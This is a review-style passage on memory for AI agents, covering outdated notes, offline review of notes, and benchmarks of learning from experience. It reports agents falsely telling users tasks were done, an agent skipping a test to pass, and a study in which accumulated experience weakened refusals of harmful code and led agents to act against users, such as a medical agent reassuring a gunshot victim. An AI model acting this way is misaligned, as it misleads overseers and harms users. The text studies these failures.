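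To confirm that errors were spreading, Xiong and colleagues reran AgentDriver with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's old outputs with correct ones, which improved its performance immediately. The uncorrected agent fell further and further behind the corrected version when it stored everything or relied on the language model's approval. With strict selection, it caught up and was slightly ahead after about 2,000 tasks.

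Filtering results before storing them can keep errors from multiplying. Suppose the program retrieves each wrong record in five later tasks, and the agent copies the error in three of them. If the program stores every result, one wrong record leads to three more, then nine, then 27. If a check catches four out of five wrong results, each wrong record leads to only 0.6 new ones on average, and the errors stop after an average of 2.5 wrong records, including the first. Real growth would be slower, because the program would retrieve each copy less often as copies accumulate, but a similar threshold would still separate errors that multiply from errors that fade.

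Deleting records also helped if the judge was good. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that had been retrieved several times and followed by poor results. With the strict judge, this raised EHRAgent's score from 38.89% to 42.65% and CIC-IoT Agent's from 63.33% to 67.67%. Many of the deleted records looked relevant, but the agent's output didn't resemble them even when the tasks were similar, so they were poor examples. With the language model as judge, the same rule lowered CIC-IoT Agent's score from 60.67% to 53.08%, presumably because it deleted good records. When Xiong and colleagues also deleted rarely retrieved records, EHRAgent had only 248 records left and scored 42.88%.

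The main weakness of these results is that the strict judge knew the correct answers, and a working agent has no such judge. The figures for strict selection are therefore closer to a target than to the results a developer should expect. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) found a related problem with ReasoningBank, whose agent judges its own attempts. As the agent drew lessons from more tasks, its score on unseen tasks rose and then fell.

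### When the facts change

Checking a note when it is written can't catch one that becomes outdated later. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested what agents do with such notes. They built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants was called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. The agent completed a task on one version, then did a similar task on either the same version or, without being told, the other. The service accepted outdated requests without an error and ignored anything it didn't recognise, so it would save a meeting with nobody invited.

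In some tests, the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, such as whether 1 or 4 was the highest priority on a scale from 1 to 4. Agents with no experience had to guess, and succeeded 63% of the time. Agents with valid experience always succeeded, and agents with outdated experience succeeded 23% of the time. When the documentation was complete, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change, and agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%.

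The experienced agents had mostly stopped checking the tools' details. At most 6% of them searched the documentation before acting, and many wrote "attendees" even though the tool's definition, which they could see, listed "guests". More practice made this worse, with success after a change falling from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten. Notes, retrieved memories and saved scripts did less damage than a full conversation history, but all of them lowered the success rate by 20 to 30 percentage points compared with valid experience.

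In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent ended by telling the user that it had done the task. An agent that saved a note after such a run would record another success for the outdated method.

Xu and colleagues tried several remedies, always with outdated experience in the agent's conversation history:

| Added to the new task | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
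|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Notice that the service had changed | 50% | |
| Standing instruction to read the documentation | 29% | |
| The same instruction next to the request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to check the saved result | 91% | 69% |

Checking the result was the only method that worked with both kinds of documentation, and it took more than twice as many model calls as an agent with valid experience needed. The services were artificial, and each change affected a single detail. The models ran in a very simple program, and a commercial coding agent with its own checking steps might do better.

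Another remedy is to remove the outdated note before the agent sees it. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this in a simulation where a hidden rule decided which tool would work. After a stable period, they reversed the rule. Agents with append-only memory, which never removes notes, then succeeded in 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for agents with no memory and 95.0% for agents using the paper's own system, TEPA. The results were almost the same when the tasks involved opening real files.

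Replacing an old note with a newer one also scored 21.0%. The program saved a new note only after a success, and an agent that kept following the outdated note rarely succeeded.

TEPA also learns from failures. Every note has a key, which identifies what it is about, and a value, which is what it claims. The program counts the later results that support the value, s, and those that contradict it, f, and estimates how likely the note is to be correct:

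q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA withdraws a note when q falls below 0.3 after at least five results. By itself, this rule would be very slow to remove a note with a good history. After 20 successes, it would take 49 failures to bring q below 0.3. TEPA therefore has a second rule, which withdraws a note when its recent success rate falls below 0.34. If the program looks at the last three results, two failures are enough. Once the old note is gone, the agent can find something else that works, and the program can propose a new note after three supporting results. Most of TEPA's remaining errors came in the first few attempts after the reversal, before there were enough failures to withdraw the old note.

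A fixed program, not a language model, chose the actions in this simulation, so the exact scores don't predict how a real agent would behave. But Xu and colleagues also found that outdated experience was worse than none in tests with six language models. TEPA also depends on knowing which notes are about the same thing, and the tests supplied clear keys to identify them. In another test, where users changed their preferences, TEPA with an extra validation step did no better overall than having no memory. When the new fact was stated outright, simple replacement did as well as TEPA, at 89.0%. On questions that required combining several facts, TEPA scored only 4.0%.

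Many other systems count how often a memory has helped, but a simple count reacts too slowly when a change makes a note wrong only some of the time. *Many Steps into One* (2026) gives an example of a note whose failure rate rises from 5% to 25%. The note still succeeds three times for every failure, so its score keeps rising if successes and failures count equally. According to the paper's analysis, ACE's counting rule has at least a 50% chance of never removing such a note, and ExpeL's has at least an 89% chance. To detect the change efficiently, a failure would have to count about seven times as much as a success.

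One change can also make several notes wrong. If the team replaces Redis, the agent has to revise the script that starts it, the workflow that calls the script and perhaps a note on how long the tests take. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) describes StateGraph, a system that records which notes depend on which others and follows those links when a fact changes. In identifying affected notes at least three links away from the change, it achieved an F1 score of 75.1 out of 100, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Without following the links, the score was 17.9. A language model that read the full history but had no stored links scored 25.7. StateGraph also checks whether a note has other support before changing it, since a note can remain true after one of the reasons for it has gone.

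Removing old material can also make an agent repeat mistakes. *AMBER* (2026) compared two memories for agents that use websites, one that the agent rewrites at each step and one that it only adds to. After a website rejected an invalid action, the agent with the rewritten memory repeated that action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for the agent with the add-only memory. Two steps after a rejection, only about a quarter of the rewritten memories still mentioned it. TEPA avoids this loss by moving withdrawn notes to an archive, where the agent no longer sees them but they remain available if the facts change back.

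### True notes in the wrong place

Archiving doesn't help with a note that is still true in some settings. The Redis note should stay in the store, but the agent needs to know that it applies only on the developer's machine. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that presented one user's personal way of making decisions as general advice for a group. It concludes that such failures often happen after retrieval, when the agent decides what to do with a memory, so finding more relevant memories won't prevent them.

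The simplest repair is to write the condition into the note: "On the developer's machine, start Redis before running the tests." This works only if the agent notices at the time that the condition matters. On Monday, it had never seen the live server, so it had no particular reason to mention the machine. It would have been more likely to add the condition later, when it could compare Monday's session with one on the server.

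### Checking notes between sessions

Offline review gives an agent that chance. Between sessions, a model rereads the stored notes alongside the original transcripts and edits the notes. Anthropic calls this dreaming and added it to its hosted agent service in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026). The main advantage is hindsight. Anthropic writes in its November 2026 article that Claude has to decide what to remember before it knows what comes next. If the tests still failed after the agent cleared the cache, and passed only after it started Redis, a reviewer can find that in the transcript and correct the note.

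A reviewer can also look across sessions. jc-aiwiki, a site with notes on an Anthropic talk, describes a demonstration with a group of agents that responded to faults in computer systems. The reviewer merged five overlapping notes into one and deleted a note that the transcripts contradicted. It also found that many alerts came exactly 60 seconds after a spike in processor use elsewhere, a pattern no single agent had seen. It marked some notes with the time they were verified and cited the transcript as evidence. Reviews can introduce errors too, but Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that every change to a note creates a permanent version, so a developer can see who changed what and restore the earlier text.

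Anthropic's clearest example of a repair comes from Pokémon Red, as 机器之心 recounts it. To reach the next city, the player has to cross the caves of Mt. Moon, entering in the west and leaving in the east. Near the entrance, the player can drop from a ledge to the road before the mountain but can't climb back up. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center as a landmark and wrote down that it was on the eastern side, when it was actually on the western side. So when Claude left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain and marked Mt. Moon as finished.

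A few steps later, Claude dropped from the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude concluded that it had walked too far west. This explanation fitted the false note, so Claude didn't correct it, and it dropped back to the earlier road three times in all. After the third time, it wrote that it should stop going round in circles. An automatic message told it to continue, and it retreated to the previous city to heal and buy supplies. It never reached the city beyond the mountain in that run.

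Anthropic then ran a review on the folder that contained the false note. Claude compared the notes with the transcripts, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected folder, it walked straight back to Mt. Moon and reached the next city. Anthropic picked this single case because it knew the folder contained an error, so it doesn't show how often a review finds errors or how often it damages correct notes. But it does show that comparing notes with transcripts can correct an error that has persisted through repeated failures in play.

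### Wikis built during review

A review can also reorganise a store. Anthropic had Claude build wikis, sets of linked pages in which each page collects information about one subject. The largest test used about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Opus 5 agents worked on the wiki in up to 128 sessions, adding pages, merging duplicates and checking claims against the files. Anthropic then scored answers to 25 questions against a list of criteria.

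With only the wiki to read, Claude met 13% of the criteria after two sessions of building and 48% after 128. With search alone, it met 53%, so even the finished wiki was less useful than searching the files. With both, it met 61% and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. If each of the 128 building sessions had used 500,000 tokens, it would take about 3,200 questions to save as many tokens as were used to build the wiki.

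The benefit of a wiki depended on the kind of question. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required information from several documents, Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. On another legal task, where most answers were in a single document that a search could find, the wiki made no clear difference. In a third case, the wiki saved no reading because it grew to 68 pages and 203 kilobytes, while the ten original documents took up only 115 kilobytes.

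Another wiki lost information because several agents wrote to it at once. The task was to describe the terms of a set of contracts, and the agents overwrote one another's entries in a shared table. A report based on this wiki covered only 41 of the 57 facts on the scoring list. Anthropic had Claude examine the failure and rewrite the instructions for building the wiki. Under the new instructions, each contract had its own page, written by a single agent to prevent overwriting. The agent quoted the terms word for word to prevent losses from careless summary.

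These wikis mostly summarise other people's documents, so they test whether a review can organise information, not whether an agent learns from its own mistakes. At least for questions that draw on many documents, they are still evidence against Kumar's view that a strong model that can search gains nothing from a review's notes.

### When the transcript is misleading

The review in the Pokémon case worked because the transcript contained the correct information. A reviewer with only the transcripts can find a note that contradicts them, but it can't find an error that appears in both.

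In the calendar runs by Xu and colleagues, for example, the transcript shows a request, a reply that the service accepted it, and a message telling the user that the meeting is scheduled. All of this supports the note "put participants in the attendees field". A reviewer might mark the note as verified, which would make later agents trust it more. A transcript of the faulty refund fix described earlier, which caused a failure a week later, would look just as convincing. An outdated note is also hard to catch from its transcript, because the method did work when the transcript was recorded.

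Cheating on a test is easier to catch, because it usually shows up in the transcript. A reviewer that reads every command would see the agent tell the program to skip the refund test. But the reviewer also has to check how the agent earned the reward. If it is told to find which methods led to success, it may turn the trick into a general rule and spread it to other projects.

The reviewer therefore needs evidence from outside the transcript. It can get some by testing notes in the environment, for instance by reading back a saved meeting. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) did this with agents that query a database whose structure changes partway through. The agent finished with a score of 0.565 when the reviewer could run its own queries, 0.500 when the reviewer could only read transcripts, and 0.215 with no memory. Letting the reviewer run queries added much less than having a memory did,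 but the advantage lasted after the database changed. The extended version of TEPA tests each proposed note before using it, on a task where the note should help, one where it might do harm, and an unrelated one.

Some notes are too dangerous to test. A reviewer shouldn't start Redis on the live server to find out whether that ruins a restore, but it can still track how much evidence supports the note. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) proposes linking each rule to the interactions it came from, so that the agent can reconsider the rule when new results arrive. With such a link, a reader of Fable 5's rule about button timing would see that it was based on catching a single Magikarp.

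### Does experience make an agent less safe?

Even accurate notes on successful work can have side effects. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether accumulated experience weakens a model's safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. They use the term misevolution for agents that go wrong through their own self-improvement. In the coding experiment, an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and wrote down strategies. The researchers then put these strategies in its context window and asked it to write harmful programs.

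The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter or so of cases with the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded. The model's weights did not change. The strategies came from fixing bugs, so they probably pushed the model towards completing whatever task it was given. But any long block of coding advice might have had some of the same effect, and the result comes from one model.

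In a second experiment, which comes closer to gaming a test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of actions and their ratings, then a request for which the highest-rated kind of action was wrong. In one case, a medical agent whose past patients had liked being reassured told someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with 0% without the histories.

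The researchers designed those histories to mislead, so 71.8% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in practice. Xu and colleagues also found that invented histories can change results. In their tests, agents copied a checking step from a handwritten history, which hid about four fifths of the damage from outdated experience. It would therefore be better to let agents build up their own experience.

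Shao and colleagues did this on a small scale, with a customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B that handled 100 simulated conversations. Every ten rounds, they tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. One run with ten test requests is too little data to conclude much from the timing. But if a single rewarded exception can have this effect, an agent may pass a safety test one week and fail it the next without any change to the model.

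Telling the agent that its memories were references and that it should decide independently helped in both experiments. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the 40 cases, the rate of harmful actions fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Such an instruction also discourages the agent from relying on good notes, and Shao and colleagues' safety scores don't measure how much useful experience it would ignore.

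## Tests of whether agents improve with experience

An agent can keep accurate notes, find them and answer questions about them without doing its next task any better. Suppose the developer asks the coding agent on Tuesday why Monday's tests failed. If it replies that Redis wasn't running, it has passed a test of recall. It has learned something useful only if it also starts Redis when Tuesday's tests fail, before it edits the code.

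### Recall and learning

The LoCoMo and LongMemEval benchmarks test recall. A model is given records of long conversations and then answers questions about facts in them. In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) use the equation 2x² + 3x − 1 = 0 to illustrate how recall differs from learning. Recalling the equation's two solutions lets an agent answer a question about them but doesn't help it solve the next quadratic equation, while recalling the quadratic formula lets it solve both.

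*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether good recall leads to good decisions. It contains 701 tasks, each a chain of sessions in which later steps depend on earlier ones. In one, an agent buys a television and later has to choose a stand that fits it. Other tasks involve planning a group trip as more travellers join, narrowing down a web search, and deriving results in mathematics or physics from earlier ones. Memory systems that score almost perfectly on LoCoMo did badly on these tasks. With a small GPT-5 model as the agent, the average success rate was 16% with the whole history in context, 12% to 14% with five dedicated memory systems, and 17% to 20% with four kinds of document search. Success on the group trips was close to zero with every method.

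These scores show that good recall isn't enough, but they don't show how much of the failure was due to memory. Each traveller's plan has 30 slots to fill under several constraints, which is hard even with perfect notes. The main comparison also lacks a run in which the agent started every session with an empty memory, so it can't show how much any of the systems helped.

### Gain over the same agent without memory

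A test of whether an agent improves with experience needs a stateless baseline, in which the same agent does the same tasks with its memory wiped before each one. The gain is the agent's average reward with accumulated experience minus its average reward in the baseline. A strong model that scores well on every task without learning anything will score just as well in the baseline, so its gain is zero.

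Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, also use a normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved:

normalised gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

Suppose an agent scores 0.40 out of 1 without memory and 0.55 with it. Its gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is 25%. The measure comes from education research, where researchers use it to compare students' scores before and after a physics course.

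A rise from 0.90 to 0.925 is a normalised gain of 25%, the same as a rise from 0.40 to 0.55, although the raw gain is only a sixth as large. Normalising lets researchers average over easy and hard tasks, but it magnifies errors when the baseline is high. If the baseline of 0.90 had been measured as 0.88 by chance, the normalised gain would have been 37.5%. The same error in the baseline of 0.40 would have raised the normalised gain only to about 27%.

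Gain also doesn't show how well an agent performs overall, because a system that starts badly and improves a lot can have a high gain and still earn a low reward. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report a normalised reward, which measures every system against the same baseline, GPT-5.4 without memory.

### Six domains with something to discover

Continual Learning Bench, published in June 2026, has 301 problems in six domains. The problems in each domain share a hidden structure, which an agent can discover from early problems and use in later ones.

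| Domain | Problems | What an agent can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Database querying | 40 questions about product reviews | Which tables and columns hold which data, and in what units |
| Software engineering | 19 bug fixes in two Python projects | Where the relevant code is and how to run the tests |
| Signal processing | 90 scans of a radio band | Which transmitters exist, including those that are silent at the moment |
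| Disease forecasting | 20 reports on a fictional disease, drawn from five studies | Which traits predict survival |
| Poker | 120 hands against opponents that follow fixed rules | How each opponent bets |
| Demand forecasting | 12 yearly forecasts for a furniture retailer | How fast sales of each kind of product grow in each city |

Two or three experts checked that the tasks in each domain were realistic and that experience should help. Most of the hidden structure is invented or disguised, so a model can't have learned it in training. The bug-fixing tasks are a partial exception, because both projects are public and a model's training data may include their code.

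In the database domain, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. One question is how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that already knows that the table g2_reviews holds the electronics reviews and the column vrf marks verified purchases needs one query and scores 0.93. An agent that has to find this out and uses three queries in total scores 0.80.

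After question 20, the database changes. Electronics gets a new price column with updated prices, but the old column stays. An agent that relies on its notes will read the old prices and get a plausible number and no error message, much like the agents in Xu and colleagues' calendar tests. Other changes, such as a renamed table, are easier to notice.

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of a model and a memory. The simplest memory, plain context, kept the whole conversation in the context window. Others had the model update a notepad, or used Mem0 or ACE. Two were the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which use compaction. Every combination except Codex went through each domain five times, with the problems in a different order where possible. Codex had a single run in most domains.

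Sonnet 4.6 with plain context had the highest normalised gain, 25.4%, followed by Claude Code with the same model at 23.9%. ACE, running on GPT-5.4, reached only 8.6% and cost the most, at $62.80 for all six domains compared with $18.40 for plain context on the same model. Applying the formula to the published totals for each domain gives these normalised gains, in percent:

| Domain | Plain context, Sonnet 4.6 | Plain context, GPT-5.4 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
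|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database querying | 25 | 24 | 36 | 7 |
| Software engineering | 23 | 7 | 27 | 18 |
| Signal processing | 24 | 38 | 20 | 0 |
| Disease forecasting | 7 | −2 | −3 | 13 |
| Poker | 3 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Demand forecasting | 71 | 57 | 42 | 13 |
| Average | 25.4 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 8.6 |

Much of the average comes from demand forecasting, where the agent sees only one store's sales for the past year but has to forecast for all three stores. Anything it keeps from earlier years therefore gives it extra data as well as a lesson about how to forecast. ACE's zero in signal processing suggests its list of lessons didn't preserve the frequencies of silent transmitters.

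In poker, one agent did much worse with memory. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over the 120 hands without memory, but only 115 with a notepad. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because the cards were the same and Sonnet 4.6 won between 285 and 317 without memory in all three of its set-ups. The opponents changed during the game, so notes about one could mislead the agent about the next.

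The agents also overreacted to recent results. In demand forecasting, one agent concluded that it had overestimated sales of king-size bed frames in New York and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. A year later, it concluded that it had underestimated them and predicted a rise from 321 to 580 over five years, although it could have estimated the growth rate from its earlier data.

Disease forecasting is the only domain in which the agent never learns its score. The agent has to compare studies that record different variables, and no system did this well. In the fifteenth report, one agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. It gave 28 of them the same figures because the current study didn't record the traits that defined them. Earlier studies had recorded some of those traits, but the agent decided that the 28 groups belonged to a different study and ignored the earlier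 evidence.

Asawa and colleagues tested whether agents kept what they had learned when conditions changed. They split the gain into the part from the first problem after a change, when the agent can rely only on older experience, and the part from the problems that follow. ACE and plain context with GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing on that first problem, so they improved mainly through repeated exposure to the same conditions.

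### Does plain context beat memory systems?

Asawa and colleagues ask whether an agent does better with its whole history or with a selection from it. They conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems.

It is unclear whether Mem0 works better than plain context. With GPT-5.4, their normalised gains were almost the same, at 20.2% for Mem0 and 20.1% for plain context. Normalised reward was 15.1% (±6.4 points) for Mem0 and 20.1% (±9.1 points) for plain context, so the margins of error are too wide to show a clear lead. Mem0 did better in database querying and software engineering, where a few short facts save many steps, and plain context did better in signal processing and demand forecasting.

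The two systems have equal gains but different rewards because Mem0 had a lower baseline. With its memory wiped, it scored lower than GPT-5.4 in plain context in five domains and the same in the sixth. Mem0's software may hinder the model when there is nothing to retrieve, or the low baseline may be due to chance, since Asawa and colleagues ran each baseline only once. In software engineering, the baselines for GPT-5.4 ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 out of 19, depending on the system around it. If Mem0 had started from the same baseline as plain context, its normalised gain in that domain would have been 17% instead of 27%. The published margins for each domain reflect only the variation between runs with memory, so they leave out the uncertainty in the baselines.

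The evidence against ACE and the notepads is stronger. Plain context beat ACE by 11.5 points with the same model. It beat a notepad by 7.2 points with Sonnet 4.6 and by 12.3 with GPT-5.4, and both differences are larger than the margins of error would explain. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad led by 9.4% to 6.2%, but that difference is within the margins.

Other tests give different results. Wei and colleagues turned existing benchmarks into sequences of tasks and compared more than ten kinds of memory. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an agent that kept its history in context completed an average of 49% of tasks across four interactive environments. Mem0 reached 50% and Agent Workflow Memory 49%. Two methods that Wei and colleagues designed did better. ExpRAG, which only retrieves records of similar tasks, reached 63%. ReMem, which also lets the agent reason and reorganise its memory several times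 before each action, reached 78%, though part of its lead may come from the extra computation.

Plain context works less well when the history is very long. The web search tasks in *MemoryArena* have records that average about 122,000 tokens per task. The small GPT-5 model succeeded on 6% of them with plain context, 24% with Mem0 and 28% with a keyword search of its records. In the other domains, where records were shorter, dedicated memory systems did no better than plain context on average and took longer to run.

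No public results show whether plain context does as well with the newest models. In late November 2026, the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* still listed the same 12 systems as the June paper, all with models that their makers have since replaced. Its average gains differ from the paper's. With GPT-5.4, they are 22.4% for Mem0, 18.9% for plain context and 15.6% for a notepad. The notepad figure is twice the one in the paper. The leaderboard's totals for signal processing match the paper's, so it probably normalises or averages the domains differently. If that choice can double a system's gain, small differences in rank are weak evidence that one system is better than another.

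Newer models have been tested on one domain, the database task, where Anthropic later measured a rise from 0.655 to 0.838 for Opus 5.5. By the formula above, that is a normalised gain of 53%. Anthropic's test used notes rather than plain context. Epoch AI has measured how much newer models learn over repeated plays of a card game, but it stopped publishing charts of those experiments in September 2026.

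### Tasks built for reuse

An agent can benefit from experience only if later tasks have something in common with earlier ones. To test how much this matters, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, designed sequences of tasks in which parts of earlier solutions, evidence or workflows could be reused, and compared them with ordinary sequences that had no such guarantee. The tasks covered coding, research and language reasoning.

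The sequences built for reuse clearly distinguished good memory designs from poor ones, but the ordinary sequences hardly did. On ordinary sequences and unseen tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made results worse. A memory that shows no benefit on unrelated tasks may therefore be poor, or the tasks may have offered nothing to reuse. Continual Learning Bench contains only sequences with a shared structure, so the gains measured on it are probably higher than an agent would achieve on a random mix of tasks.

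Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern across datasets. ReMem outperformed plain history by more when the tasks in a dataset were more alike, as measured by their embeddings. The correlation was 0.72 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gains were large on household tasks in ALFWorld and small on a set of graduate-level science questions.

### A stored rule that seldom reached the agent

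When tasks are very similar, it is hard to tell whether an agent has learned a rule or is copying an old answer. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) separates the two using the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Each time a puzzle's rule recurs, a program generates a new grid, so the rule still applies but an old answer no longer fits. In the main sequence, each of 25 rules appears eight times, with gaps between appearances.

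The agent pays for help. A demonstration of the rule costs 1 and so does a wrong answer, with a limit of eight of each. A puzzle that it never solves costs the full 16. At the end, Lenton and colleagues freeze the agent's memory and give it 100 new puzzles with the old rules and 100 puzzles with rules it has never met. They measure the share of its spending that experience saves:

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

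U₀ is the share of the budget that the agent uses without memory, and U is the share it uses with memory. If experience cuts the share from 20% to 15%, S is 25%.

Lenton and colleagues compared prime-agent, a general framework that gives a model tools and lasting notes, with two other programs. The first stores the demonstrations the agent has bought and shows them again for free when the rule returns, without learning anything about the rule. Most tests of memory lack this comparison. The second has the model write code for each rule, checks the code against the demonstrations and runs it automatically when the rule returns. The table shows the percentage saved on new puzzles that use rules the agent has already met.

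| What carried over | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37 | 44 |
| A checked program for each rule | 65 | 81 |
| The agent's own notes in prime-agent | −1 | 25 |
| The same, with instructions to save a checked program for each rule | 3 | 74 |

With its standard instructions, prime-agent saved less with either model than storing the demonstrations did. GLM-5.3 Flash had written down a rule for every task, but prime-agent showed it only six notes per puzzle and chose them before receiving the puzzle. The right rule therefore reached the model on 40 of 154 occasions, or 26%. Six rules drawn at random from the 25 would include the right one 24% of the time. In the formula for how often a mistake recurs, w was close to 1 but r was 0.26, so even perfect use of the notes would have prevented only about a quarter of the repeated mistakes.

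Other frameworks failed at different steps. With GPT-6 Luna as the model, prime-agent kept a note for later sessions only if the agent marked it as global, and the agent never did, although its instructions explained this. The hermes-agent framework loaded its notes every time, but they contained general advice that didn't reduce spending. The openclaw framework never moved anything into long-term memory. When Lenton and colleagues told the agents to write, check and save a program for each rule, spending fell by between 62% and 72% in all three frameworks. The frameworks could store and reuse what mattered, but their standard instructions didn't lead the model to do it.

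No memory method produced a measurable saving on unfamiliar rules, even with good notes, although all the rules are built from a library of 160 basic operations. However, when Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash during the sequence, the training saved 57% on old rules and 29% on new ones. Part of this saving came from learning to operate prime-agent, and the method needs a stronger model as a teacher.

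These results come from fairly small models on the easiest of the benchmark's three levels. One of the researchers works for a company that builds agent systems, though it makes none of the three frameworks. Neither point affects the finding about the six notes, because the records show which notes the model received.

### Why published gains are hard to compare

A 20-point gain can mean quite different things in two papers, partly because some tests repeat the same tasks, so an agent can copy its old answers. Continual-ARC avoids this by using new grids, and even there the stored demonstrations alone saved 37% to 44%. Without that comparison, a framework that saved 30% would have looked successful, even though it saved less than the demonstrations alone.

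Task order also affects the result. LifeMem's score of 44.13% with GPT-4o-mini came from a sequence that grouped similar tasks together. When Qiu and colleagues shuffled the tasks, LifeMem scored 39.63% and lost almost 30% of its gain over the agent without memory. Holding back new trajectories and adding them to memory five at a time recovered a little under half of that loss. Users don't usually sort their requests by type, so the lower score may be closer to what an agent would achieve in practice.

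Task difficulty also affects the results. In tests by Wei and colleagues, ExpRAG with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69% on two environments when the hard tasks came first and 57% when the easy tasks came first. They suggest that successes on hard tasks are more useful later. *ContinualSkillBench* arranges 100 linked tasks in each of five domains from easy to hard. Because the tasks get harder, an agent's score may fall even while it is learning, so its learning curve is hard to interpret without a stateless baseline. In the main setting of *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an agent must pass each level to unlock the next, so weak agents see fewer tasks and have less experience to learn from.

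Extra attempts can also raise an agent's success rate without any learning. If an agent without memory succeeds 40% of the time and all tasks are equally hard, it will solve 87% of them at least once in four independent attempts (1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87). If the agent also solves 87% within four attempts when given memory, its notes haven't helped. A fair comparison gives both agents the same number of attempts and the same way of knowing when to stop. In the *MemRL* experiments, retrying without memory did almost as well as using memory for the same number of rounds.

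Tests also differ in how much feedback they give agents. Wei and colleagues tell every agent whether its answer was correct, so it can keep its successes and discard its failures. When agents stored both, ExpRAG's success rate on ALFWorld with Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 59% to 25%. ReMem, which can remove bad records itself, fell only from 66% to 57%. Agents in Continual-ARC also learn whether an answer is right, but they never see the right answer and are penalized for each mistake. In ordinary work the feedback may be wrong or missing, as with the faulty refund fix, so gains measured with perfect feedback will probably be smaller there.

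The gain also depends on the model. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) reports that replaying past experience can help agents, but that smaller models and models optimised for reasoning benefit less. Wei and colleagues, however, report the largest benefits for smaller models. In Continual-ARC, the smaller Qwen model gained almost nothing from instructions that helped GLM-5.3 Flash a great deal. A weak model has more room to improve but may write worse notes or fail to use them, so the gain measured on one model is a poor guide to the gain on another.

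Finally, a weak baseline makes any gain look larger. Wei and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged a 24% success rate across the four interactive environments with the plainest set-up. A standard method called ReAct, in which the model reasons before each action, reached 57% without memory of earlier tasks. ReMem's 78% is 54 points above the plainest set-up but 21 points above ReAct. ReAct also beat Mem0 and most of the other existing memory systems in that comparison.

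Wiping an agent's memory doesn't always give a strong baseline either, because the software that manages the memory can itself lower the agent's score. Qwen3.5-9B solved 31 of Continual-ARC's 100 unfamiliar puzzles in a simple loop, but only 18 in prime-agent with an empty memory. A system that starts from a low baseline can show a large gain and still perform badly. In the disease forecasts of Continual Learning Bench, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the 12 systems, 0.795, rising from −1.579 without its notes to −0.784 with them. That was still the worst total score of the 12, and its forecasts were less accurate than giving every group the average survival rate in the current study.

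## Retrieval compared with long context and with retraining

A developer who wants a coding agent to benefit from its earlier work can build a searchable store of that work, have the agent read its entire history in every session, or train the model on that history.

### What each approach offers

Supporters of retrieval, such as Luo and colleagues, see memory as a link between the model's frozen knowledge and a changing environment. The agent reads only what is relevant to its current task.

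Supporters of long context see the selection of memories as the weak point of retrieval, since the agent may fail to save the right memory or fail to find it. A model with the full record in its context avoids both risks. Plain context did well on Continual Learning Bench, which fits this argument.

Supporters of retraining object that retrieval and long context both leave the model's weights unchanged. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, compare current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. An agent that has to read about Redis every morning has the same problem, even if its notes are good. Once the knowledge is in the weights, the agent can use it without searching for it.

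| | Retrieval | Long context | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of learning | Next session, after one event | Next session, after one event | After a training run, usually on many examples |
| Cost per use | Low | High, and rises with the history | Nothing extra once training is paid for |
| Capacity | Almost unlimited, but searching gets harder | The length of the context window | Large, but new material can damage old abilities |
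| Transfer to unfamiliar tasks | Good only if the store holds something relevant | Good only if the history holds something relevant | Sometimes good, sometimes very poor |
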